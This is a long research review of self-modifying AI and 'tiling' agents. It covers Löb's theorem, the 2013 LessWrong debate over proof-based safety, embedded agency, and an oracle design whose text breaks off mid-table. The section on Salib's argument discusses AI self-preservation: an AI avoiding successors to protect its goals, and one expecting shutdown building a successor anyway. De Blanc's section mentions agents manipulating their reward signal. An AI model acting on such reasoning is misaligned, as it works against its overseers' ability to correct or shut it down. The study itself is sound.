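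They think more highly of a result that Fallenstein published in 2013. It gives an infinite series of theories, all of which prove only true statements, and each of which proves that the next can be trusted. Since the series has no last member, a program can go on approving successors indefinitely. But the trust covers only statements of the form "at every time step, X holds", where a computer can check each step. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form, but "someone eventually presses the button" does not, since no single step could show it to be false. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how to put a comparison of total reward into the required form, provided that later rewards count for less and everything in the calculation is computable. For safety properties, the restriction seems fairly minor.

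Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for a way to let every generation use the same theory. Their method, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. The theory's trust axiom is that, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose the successor proves that its plan keeps the files safe for κ steps. The first program can then conclude that the plan keeps them safe for κ − 1 steps. The written theory stays the same from one generation to the next, but if κ is 5, trust still runs out after five rounds, as it did for T₅. Because κ is unspecified, it's hard to know how long the guarantee lasts.

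### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, but a program could instead assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result of this kind by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The draft describes a way around this limit, in which a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly. For example, if the system gives a statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does so.

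Consider a sentence H that means "the probability of H is less than 0.5". If the system gave H a probability of 0.4, it would give probability 1 to the claim that H's probability is below 0.5. That claim is H itself, so H's probability would be 1, not 0.4. A probability of 0.6 fails in a similar way. The only value left is exactly 0.5, and the system avoids contradiction because it has access to its own probabilities to any desired precision but not exactly.

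This avoids the obstacle, but Demski and colleagues note that such a system is not computationally feasible. Fallenstein also found that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form. An agent can put off pressing the button whether it has proved that the button will be pressed later or only considers this highly probable.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities behave like market prices, and no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. They proved that a reasoner using this method comes to trust its future self. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it gives the statement at least about 90 per cent now.

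This holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that the early probabilities can be almost anything, because the reasoner has had little time to compute. A program that has to decide about a rewrite today has no guarantee that its trust is already reasonable. Trusting its later beliefs is also not enough for it to trust its later decisions, because those depend on its goals and its rule for choosing as well.

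### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

More recent work on trust in decisions mostly abandons proof. *seeking collaborators*, a call on the Alignment Forum for people to work on tiling, includes a comment that probabilistic results now look strong enough and rely on less suspicious solutions than the Löbian approach. Very few people work in the field. The call's author knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it, and thought the theorems were still far from offering much practical advice.

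In *Understanding Trust*, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if the agent trusts its later self in this sense. This is a weaker requirement than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, since the agent needs no proof that its successor will reach the goal.

Many ordinary ways of making decisions still fail. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10. An agent that always decides on its latest information will refuse, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An agent using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the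 action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 without needing to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses its whole plan at once. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on its behaviour, not on how it is built or how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but they find it unsatisfying because there is no later decision for the agent to trust.

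An agent might instead make each choice separately, when it comes up, without knowing what it will choose later. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red. The theorem therefore has to assume that problems like this do not arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and cannot force further self-modifications, which rules out most of what people mean by recursive self-improvement.

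Another assumption is that the agent can judge the value of its best later choice before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They admit that this assumption comes close to breaking the Vingean requirement, and they present their results as sketches.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax this assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then modifying itself can look better than staying unchanged by at most the same ε. For an agent that learns from experience, the average error tends to zero under further conditions on how the agent learns and on how its choices in different situations depend on each other.

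If the proofs hold up, this is an advance on assuming near-perfect foresight. But the average error can tend to zero even when some early errors are large, and a single bad rewrite may be permanent. Demski and colleagues raise the related difficulty that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Keeping the chain going without trust

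Even a program that doesn't need to trust its successors' proofs can't always tell which changes are improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers automated gates, which are procedures that always finish and either accept or reject a proposed change. It proves that, if programs may run for any length of time, no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and that the current program scores 0. A candidate can run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate accepts it, so that accepting it gains nothing, and 1 if the gate rejects it, so that rejecting it misses an improvement.

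A gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs never accepts a bad change, provided that what its theory proves is true, but it misses infinitely many improvements. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. Löb's theorem does not rule it out either. It blocks a program that must prove, in T, that whatever its successor proves in T is true. A program that relies on tests does not need such a proof, and one that relies on proofs can use a weaker requirement.

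The folder program shows how. It had to pass on the property that a program writes only to the folder and installs only programs that have this whole property. If version 2 judges version 3 by looking for a proof in T, version 1 cannot show that version 2 has the property without trusting T's proofs. Suppose we weaken the property slightly, so that a program writes only to the folder and installs a new program only after finding a proof in T that the new program has this same weaker property. Version 1 can now verify version 2 by reading its code, because the weaker property requires version 2 to find a proof but does not require the proof's conclusion to be true. Version 2 can verify version 3 in the same way, with the same T, and so on for any number of generations.

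This does not give version 1 a proof that version 10 will write only to the folder. But the builders can draw that conclusion if they believe that what T proves about programs is true, as they presumably do, since they chose T. The proof checker Milawa extends itself in a similar way, by proving that anything a new checker accepts was already provable.

With the weaker property, version 1 can establish that it may install version 2, but not that doing so will help. That isn't enough for a Gödel machine, which requires a proof that the change will help. A chain of proofs can therefore keep a program within a limit such as the folder, generation after generation, without showing that any of the changes is an improvement.

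## The 2013 dispute over whether safe self-modification needs proof

In 2013, LessWrong users argued at length over whether someone building a self-improving AI would be making a mistake by relying on good tests and careful judgement instead of a chain of proofs. The forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* had announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, and some readers doubted that a self-improving AI would need to prove anything. Benja Fallenstein, who was then studying mathematical models of behaviour at Bristol University, defended the need for proof. Her most technical opponent was Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification.

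Steinhardt thought Löb's theorem mattered little, for two reasons. People predict their own future behaviour fairly well without proofs, and he saw no argument that AIs should be different. Researchers also routinely prove facts about programs, although in theory no method works for all programs.

### A billion changes

Fallenstein answered the point about people with a thought experiment. Suppose a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a program that reproduces the workings of his brain, tries to become superintelligent while keeping his values. It makes billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up with very different values or stop working, unless it realised that it could not reach the confidence each change requires and gave up long before the billionth change. The only way she knew to be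 confident enough about most of the changes was formal proof checked by machine.

The numbers show why. Suppose the emulation misjudges only one change in a million, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes a billion changes without an error is

> (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴³⁴

To keep the total risk at 1%, a system that makes 10⁹ changes to itself would have to limit the risk of error to about one in 10¹¹ per change, since 10⁹ × 10⁻¹¹ = 0.01. Fallenstein gave the same figure, one in 100 billion, in an interview with MIRI's director, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser 2013). She said a risk this low would be sufficient but is "not really necessary".

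Trials could hardly establish such a low rate. Being 95% confident that a way of judging changes errs less than once in 10¹¹ cases would require about 3 × 10¹¹ trials without an error, which would take nine and a half years at a thousand trials a second. Fallenstein also had a more basic objection to trials. They would have to show whether an early rewrite will still have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having the AI's future resources.

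### Do the errors add up?

The 1% figure holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The figure of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ depends on independence. Suppose all the emulation's judgements rest on one belief about brains, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, and are correct if the belief is true. If each change carries a risk of one in a million, the risk that any of the billion changes goes wrong is then also one in a million.

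Proofs have a similar structure, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the same discussions. If the axioms are true, every theorem is true, however many there are, so the risk of a false axiom doesn't grow with each new proof. This seems a better argument for proof than the idea that proofs make us almost certain, because nobody can be sure to one part in 10¹¹ that a set of axioms describes a real machine. Likewise, a 1% chance that the specification leaves out something important is a 1% risk for the whole series of successors, but if the omission is real, it affects every one of them.

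Steinhardt thought that statistics could also link the errors in this way. He suggested using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If a gambler with 99 coins plays an opponent with one, and they bet a coin on each fair toss until someone has all 100, the match may last any number of tosses, but the gambler's chance of ruin is exactly 1%. For an AI, the coins would stand for a margin of safety, and running out would mean catastrophe. The AI would accept a risk only if it expected to gain at least as much safety in return, for example by learning something that makes later changes less dangerous.

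Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal without saying how to reach it. Yudkowsky asked what would guarantee that the bets are fair, since test results stop applying when conditions change. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can suggest methods for solving it. The gambler's example shows that a long series of risky steps need not end in ruin, but a gambler can count coins, and nobody in the exchange proposed a comparable measure of safety for a self-modifying AI.

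Jonah Sinick, another LessWrong writer, observed that the risk from each change could also shrink as the program improves. If the first change has a 1% chance of disaster, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the total risk is about 1.1%. A program that gets better at judging changes might achieve something like this, although it would make the earliest changes, which carry most of the risk, when its judgement was worst.

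The calculation also assumes that nobody catches an error in time. With one error per million changes, a billion changes contain about a thousand errors. Suppose a separate check catches all but one in 100,000 of them, and the program reverts to its previous version whenever an error is caught. The expected number of uncaught errors is then 0.01, which meets the 1% target even though neither safeguard is perfect.

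This works only if the check doesn't fail for the same reason as the original judgement. A bad change to a sorting routine leaves the check intact, but a bad change to the program's definition of an error may disable it. Fallenstein made a similar distinction in the interview. She thought an AI might rely on experience when changing its image-processing code, where it can recover from a mistake, but probably not when changing the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals. Freezing the checking code would somewhat limit the program's freedom to improve, but its builders would no longer need a proof for every change to that code.

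The number of changes matters just as much. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of error, 10,000 changes carry a total risk of only about 1%. Yudkowsky argued that human reasoning is no evidence that billions of changes would be safe, because people don't make billions of successive changes to themselves. Sinick asked why an AI would need to make that many, and got no firm answer in the exchange.

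### Choosing successors that are easy to check

Steinhardt's point about program verification concerns undecidability. A question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that whether a program will ever stop is undecidable, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. An AI might still be able to check particular successors, because undecidability only rules out an algorithm that works for every program.

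An AI can avoid successors that are hard to check, because it chooses which ones to consider. Steinhardt described a program that repeatedly picks an action, updates its record of the world and calculates a utility. The program would replace its routine for picking actions if, from some point on, the new routine always gave higher utility than the old one. He thought it was probably undecidable whether an arbitrary routine meets this condition, but the program can limit itself to routines for which this is easy to determine. For example, it can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and draw an arrow from piece A to piece B whenever some state in A can lead to some state in B. The result is a finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them, and a computer can check all of its possible paths.

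Suppose a program controls a heater and must never let a room get above 30 degrees. A proposed successor turns the heater on below 24 degrees and off from 24 upwards. The heater raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees per step, and the room never warms up while the heater is off. Three pieces are enough:

| Piece | Heater | Where the next step can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24 degrees | on | below 24, or 24 to 30 (at most 26) |
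| 24 to 30 degrees | off | below 24, or 24 to 30 |
| Above 30 degrees | off | any piece |

No arrow leads from the first two pieces to the third, so a room that starts at 30 degrees or below never gets hotter than 30. The check covers infinitely many temperatures with three rows. It assumes that the room never warms up while the heater is off, which is false on a hot afternoon.

This method can reject a safe successor. The automaton may contain a path to danger that no real run follows, because the states that enter a piece may not be the ones that lead from it to a dangerous piece. Steinhardt accepted that an AI would lose some safe changes but did not think this very restrictive.

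Another commenter, who worked on program analysis, objected to Steinhardt's remark that undecidability rarely comes up in practice. The commenter said it comes up all the time, and that researchers deal with it by designing algorithms and even whole programming languages in which undecidable questions cannot arise. The correction still supports the advice, since a self-improving program could write its successors in such a language.

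Fallenstein did not dispute this. She said that nobody familiar with Rice's theorem thinks it rules out useful program analysis, and that MIRI's argument had never been about undecidability. Steinhardt had also suggested that every proposed change should come with a proof of its safety, and she replied that MIRI's work started from that idea. They disagreed less than it seemed about whether a formal model is necessary, because checking a finite automaton is itself a proof inside a formal model. A self-improving program could use the method to avoid Löb's theorem, but it would still need a model.

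### The millionth successor

Fallenstein's main answer was that such checks work only when the checker can examine the program in detail. In a sequence where AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and so on, AI₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ may rest on principles that nobody today understands, and its builder, AI₉₉₉,₉₉₉, will be much more intelligent than we are. We can't divide the states of AI₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ into pieces in advance. We can only argue that it is safe because AI₉₉₉,₉₉₉ builds only safe programs, which is true because AI₉₉₉,₉₉₈ builds only programs that build safe programs, and so on back to AI₁. AI₁ needs the same argument, because it can't foresee the design either. Löb's theorem applies here because the argument requires each program to trust the reasoning of the next.

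Steinhardt was not convinced that he would reason this way. He found the case for studying Löb's theorem very abstract and wanted a concrete example of a system that runs into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only simplified models, since nobody could write down any real self-improving AI. She guessed that he expected to find some form of reasoning closer to human thought, safe enough for self-modification and not subject to Löb's theorem. He said this was essentially his view. She thought it possible but unlikely, and asked how anyone would find it. Steinhardt planned to discuss the technical points with Paul Christiano in person, and the public exchange went little further.

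Fallenstein was right that we need general arguments about successors whose designs we can't inspect. But these arguments don't require each program to trust the next one's proofs, as the folder program showed. That program's method works only if someone can write down the limit at the start. Fallenstein wanted assurance that a distant successor would not, for instance, run simulations that accidentally contain suffering beings. Nobody has formally defined such simulations, so there is no limit for each program to pass on.

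### One architecture among very many

Sinick mainly objected to the choice of problem. A self-improving AI might resemble a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions, or even the Chinese economy, which he described as a self-improving system that had become better at raising GDP. He guessed that the first AI with general intelligence would have many specialised, interacting modules, as he thought people do, and no mathematically defined utility function. If there were about 10¹⁰ equally likely designs, research on one would almost certainly be irrelevant.

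Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would imply that sixty years of AI research could have produced nothing useful. He argued that ideas carry over from one program to another. He said the paper on tiling agents was an attempt to start on a difficult question by building a simple formal model and finding exactly where it fails. The paper didn't claim that Löb's theorem would block AI or that anyone should build an AI on this design. He added that a paper showing how one economy could build another while keeping the same basic prices would also be progress on preserving goals.

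Sinick answered that engineers usually narrow down a huge range of designs by experiment. If they find that a material is too weak for any bridge, for example, they can rule out every design that uses it. He expected AI to develop the same way and thought safety research would be easier once people could see what kind of AI was coming.

Later work supports Yudkowsky's view that the question could outlast its first formal version, since Demski and colleagues took it up again without agents that rely on proofs. But in his reply Yudkowsky defends a research programme, partly by giving up the claim that real systems would work like the model. A response to one summary of this work, in a document that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published about MIRI's research, went further. According to that response, the systems the researchers had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than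 people do. If so, the research can be worthwhile even if the necessity claim is false.

### An AI with reasons not to improve

Fallenstein's emulation might stop changing itself because it couldn't be sure of keeping its values. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, turned this possibility into a general prediction in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable predecessor for the same reasons that it threatens people, so an AI that understands the danger will avoid creating a more capable successor.

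Giving the successor the same training goal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI earns rewards for making paperclips, which it does by bending wire, and comes to value the bending itself. It trains a more capable successor on the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting clips from molten metal is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal and may become a dangerous rival. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, where keys were always scarcer than chests. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, including ones it didn't need.

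An AI that edits itself faces the same danger. In replies to comments on the Alignment Forum, posted as petersalib, he added that a changed version would want to keep its new goals rather than change back. The AI might be able to stop just before its goals shifted, but probably only if it could read those goals from its own parameters, which nobody knew how to do.

Salib expected AIs to recognise this risk before they could improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they could control what their successors want. He therefore predicted that, if the AIs had a say in the matter, progress would level off at roughly human ability until someone solved the problem of passing on goals. He conceded that people might push ahead regardless.

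The best reply is that a reason for caution isn't necessarily a reason to stop. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to bend a million clips if it stays as it is. A successor that shares its goal would bend 20 million, and one that does not would bend none. Building the successor then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a shared goal is above 5%. Good test results might provide that much confidence without a proof. Staying the same also has risks. Salib himself notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects its owners to switch it off next year has little to lose by building a successor that might share its goals.

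Salib's argument supports the claim that an agent has reason to want assurance before it changes itself if it cares about its present goals. How much assurance it needs depends on what it could gain and lose, and the argument doesn't require the assurance to come from a formal model.

### How much the proofs would have to cover

Even Fallenstein did not think an AI would model everything formally. She told Muehlhauser that a realistic AI would never literally prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. She expected it to prove how its code would behave on ideal hardware, or on hardware with a known limit on errors, and then to use probabilities and error correction to handle real chips and the physical world. It might prove only that an image-processing routine always finishes within a certain number of steps.

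Muehlhauser objected that verification scales badly, partly because people must spend many hours writing specifications. Fallenstein answered that future AIs would be better at such work than people and wouldn't tire of it. That may be true of an advanced AI, but it doesn't help with the early rewrites, which need proofs just as much and happen when the program is least capable.

Nobody in this dispute showed that a program must have a formal model to improve at all. To improve reliably, however, a program needs something with the main advantage of proof, a risk that doesn't grow with every change, if it will make an enormous number of changes, one uncaught mistake could be permanent, and no trial can reproduce the conditions that matter. Formal proof is the best-understood way to get this, though the dispute did not show that it is the only one. A program that changes itself once a week,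 on a machine where an operator tests each version and can restore the previous one, does not meet these conditions.

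## A computer that holds a complete model of its world and of itself

Fallenstein expected a realistic AI to prove things about its code and use probabilities to reason about the physical world. In a 2010 LessWrong post, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, cousin_it had instead described a program whose axioms cover its whole world, including the machine it runs on.

The world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. The best known is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A pattern that never changes is called a still life. One example is the block, a square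 of four live cells, which stays the same because each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell around them has more than two. Other patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and glider guns keep producing them. According to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, the starting pattern determines everything that follows, and some patterns can act as general-purpose computers or build other patterns.

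### Three goals for the same machine

The computer in the thought experiment is a pattern of this kind. Its axioms describe the rule of the automaton and the starting state of the grid, including the computer itself, which it can describe by the same trick as a quine. It has a proof checker and a goal, written as a statement about the grid. When the program returns a value, a register holds it, and the computer's actuators, such as a pair of glider guns, fire in a sequence that depends on it. Colliding gliders can build things. What cousin_it calls the coupling axiom connects the register to the actuators, so the program can search for a value r and a proof that

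> if the register holds r, then the goal comes true.

Suppose the grid is empty apart from the computer, and the goal is a completely empty grid. The program looks for a value that makes the guns set off a process that erases everything, including the computer. It then returns that value and halts. Nothing in the design discourages this, because the model treats the computer as another group of cells and the goal gives it no value.

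Suppose the goal is a stable grid with as many blocks as possible. Each block needs a gap around it, so a 3,000 by 3,000 grid whose opposite edges join can hold a million blocks, one for every 3 × 3 square. A grid that full has no room for the computer, which would have to become blocks too. An infinite grid has no maximum, so the program can instead look for a pattern that produces blocks at a high rate.

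In the last example, a rectangle contains an unknown still life, and the goal is to move it 100 cells to the right and change nothing else. The computer has no sensors and returns a single value, which has to work for every still life the rectangle might contain. Whatever the guns build must therefore include a sensor, so that it can behave differently depending on what it finds. cousin_it, who had not expected this, suggests using a slow spaceship that feels its way one cell at a time, or shooting the pattern to pieces and examining the debris. The post doesn't prove that any such device would work. In the Game of Life, where nothing conserves energy, touching a pattern the wrong way can set off an explosion that spreads at the automaton's speed of light.

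These examples count against the bounding claim. Like the wing program, this computer only searches inside a formal model. But the wing program's model covers only the numbers in a simulator, while the coupling axiom connects one number to the whole future of the grid. A program still cannot aim at what its model leaves out, but adding physics to the model widens what the program can aim at, and a complete model leaves nothing out.

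The limits on what a program does come from its goal. The program that covers the grid with blocks and the one that moves a single pattern can have the same axioms, proof checker and guns. The second leaves the rest of the grid alone only because its goal includes "change nothing else". Weak actuators limit a program little, since the guns only have to build the first of a series of machines.

### Does the goal stay the same?

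cousin_it noticed that the computer may take itself apart for materials but never drifts away from its goal, as long as its model describes the world well. The post concludes that stable goals may depend more on getting the model and the self-description right than on any deep theory of goals. Putting human values into a form that a machine can use looked even harder.

In the comments, the user Nesov objected that this assumes nothing disturbs the calculation. If a stray glider hits the computer before it returns its value, the proof no longer describes what happens. cousin_it replied that the computer needs protection only at the start, because its first action could be to build a better-shielded successor with the same goal. Nesov answered that the successor might be slightly worse than it should be, and its own successor slightly worse again, until by the trillionth step the result is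 a disaster. cousin_it agreed, but made an exception for a program that knows the physics perfectly and checks its proofs, since a theorem is still true after a trillion steps.

That exception covers the simple examples, in which the program proves directly what all the later machinery will do. If the machinery itself acts on proofs it has not yet found, Löb's theorem is an obstacle again. Another commenter observed that the machines in these examples probably need no general intelligence, so they hardly test whether an intelligent successor would keep its goal.

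A program can also have good reason to give its successor a different goal. Suppose a rival computer will destroy the block-maker unless the block-maker changes its goal to filling only the upper half of the grid. Half a grid of blocks is better than none, so the original goal favours the change. Another commenter proposed this example, and cousin_it accepted it. After the change, the new program will leave the lower half empty even if the rival disappears.

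### Comparing choices it will not make

Knowing its own code can lead a program to a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the program takes $5 it gets x, and if it takes $10 it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

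If the program found a proof of the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because standard logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

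The self-destructing computer is safe from this. If its axioms are true and it proves that returning r empties the grid, then it returns r and the grid does become empty. The danger arises with goals like "as many blocks as possible", if the program has to compare values it will not return. Its designers could have it calculate what would happen if something overwrote the register with each value in turn. But if the grid contains a second copy of the computer, which always returns the same value as the original, this method can predict combinations of values that never occur.

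*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes agents that learn to predict their own actions along with everything they observe. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a copy of it will do.

### A world too big to describe

The computer can hold a complete model because the grid starts out almost empty. Apart from the rule, which takes a few sentences, it only has to describe itself. Suppose instead that it has a neighbouring region of 100,000 by 100,000 cells, each equally likely to be live or dead. An exact description of the region would take about 10 billion bits. Storing one bit takes a pattern of several cells, so the memory would be bigger than the region.

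Demski and Garrabrant make this point about any agent that is part of its world. But they add that an agent might have the right physics and starting conditions in its model and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The computer on the empty grid is in this position. Its description of the world is short and exact, but answering many questions about the distant future would take more steps than it could ever carry out.

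More memory would not remove every difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and deliberately choose a different route. No map can be right, because the map helps determine the route.

### Agents that leave themselves out

Many formal models of AI avoid these problems by putting the agent outside its world. The standard example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Only actions, observations and rewards pass between AIXI and its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, because nothing that happens in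 the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot near a furnace whose heat would flip bits in the robot's memory. AIXI can represent the motors no longer responding or the camera showing only noise, but it cannot represent the heat changing how it chooses, because all its plans assume that it will go on choosing the best action. It would misjudge a rewrite of its own code for the same reason. A program that chooses changes to itself by predicting their effects therefore needs some representation of itself, though not necessarily a formal or complete one.

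Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, predicting actions and observations together as one sequence. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each observation repeats the last action. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. A corrected version learns any deterministic environment that a computer can simulate. They think more highly of a version called reflective AIXI, which can treat itself as part of the world, but it needs unlimited computing power, and they leave open how it would handle recursive self-improvement.

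Fallenstein and Soares include hardware damage in their model. After a rewrite, their agent either makes another observation and acts on it or, with some probability, suffers a breakdown after which its code no longer determines its behaviour. They prove that the agent can justify minor changes to itself under three conditions:

- Its theory correctly describes the effect of the rewrite, including the chance and cost of a breakdown.
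- With that risk counted, the new program's fallback action is expected to do at least as well as the old one's.
- The agent's theory establishes that what the new program proves about its actions is true.

Suppose the old fallback is worth 0.70, the new one is worth 0.72 when the hardware works, and a breakdown is worth 0. If the chance of a breakdown is 1%, the rewrite is worth at least 0.99 × 0.72 = 0.7128, so the agent can accept it. If the chance is 5%, that lower bound drops to 0.684, which is less than 0.70, and the argument fails. The agent doesn't need a theory of how chips overheat, but somebody has to supply the right probability. Because of Löb's theorem, the last condition fails when both programs use the same consistent theory.

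### Learning the self-model

An agent could also learn about itself from experience. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, starts from the problem that an agent with limited computing power cannot work out what it would do with more, because that calculation would itself need the extra power. His agent looks back at its history instead. For each past action, taken at step i, it calculates how much utility has followed up to the present step t:

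> value = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i) uₜ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here uᵢ is the utility at step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The division makes short records comparable with long ones. For example, if γ is 0.5 and the utility is always 0.6, three steps give 1.05 / 0.875 = 1.2, and ten steps also give 1.2.

The agent adds these values to its observations and looks for the program that best explains the whole record, with a preference for short programs. This program is a single model of the agent and its environment. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted value. If extra memory has brought more utility in the past, the model can predict a gain from adding more. Hibbard compares this to chess, where people can use the measured relation between a program's search depth and its rating to estimate the strength of an improved program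 before building it.

The agent needs no proof and no assumption about its future form, but its record may contain nothing like the change it is considering. Hibbard also argues that agents could avoid Löb's theorem because the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, at most 10¹²⁰ bits, and every question can be settled in a theory of finitely many possibilities. However, no agent could work through that many possibilities. Hibbard considers inaccurate models and limited memory and speed more serious problems than the logical ones.

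### Goals that depend on old physics

An agent that learns may discover that its goal was defined using incorrect physics. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as distinct objects, in which case the goal no longer determines which states are good. A safety limit defined in the same terms would lose its meaning too.

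De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and scoring it in the old model. He looks for the translation that lets each model predict the other's results as closely as possible. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers there are five cells. The best translation his program found matches the new end cells to the old ones, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as it should.

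Suppose the agent's goal had been the third cell from the left. Under the same translation, the new fourth cell scores 1 and the new third cell about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. This is correct if the programmers meant "next to the right-hand end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fitted the same cell in the old model, so that model does not show which one they meant.

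De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. A goal defined by what the agent's sensors report, like AIXI's, would still apply if the agent's theory of physics changed, but he objects that an agent might manipulate the signal instead of changing the world as its builders intended. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people keep their values when theories of physics change because those values concern everyday things, not atoms and quarks. A goal that doesn't mention physics, such as proving a given theorem, would not need translating either.

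## A self-improving optimizer confined to formally stated problems

In February 2012 the LessWrong user jacobt proposed a self-improving program whose goals are defined without reference to physics. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* describes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle takes problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as proving a given statement, writing software to a specification or working out how a protein folds. jacobt thought that a program confined to these problems could become extremely capable without becoming dangerous.

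### Four parts, one of which can change

The design consists of:

- A set of training problems. Each comes with a small program that gives any answer a mark from 0 to 1.
- An optimizer, which takes a problem and returns an answer. People write the first version. jacobt left it unspecified because he considered it a really hard problem.
- A scorer, which rates any proposed optimizer by running it on the training problems.
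- A loop, which asks the current optimizer for a better optimizer and installs the result if the scorer rates it higher.

Only the optimizer can change. People may also submit improvements to it, under the same rule.

On one problem, the optimizer's result is the mark for its answer minus a charge for running time:

> result = mark − r × steps

Here r is the cost of a step. A negative result counts as 0, as does running out of time, which happens after 1/r steps. The scorer then adds the results for all n training problems, subtracts a charge for the length of the optimizer's source code after compression, and divides by n:

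> score = (result₁ + … + resultₙ − c × length) / n

Suppose there are three training problems, the penalty is 10⁻⁶ per step and 10⁻⁴ per byte of code, and the current optimizer scores 0.50. Candidate A uses a general method to search for answers. Candidate B stores the best answers people have found to these three problems and looks them up.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing numbers that add up to zero | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
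| Folding a protein | 0.8 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 |
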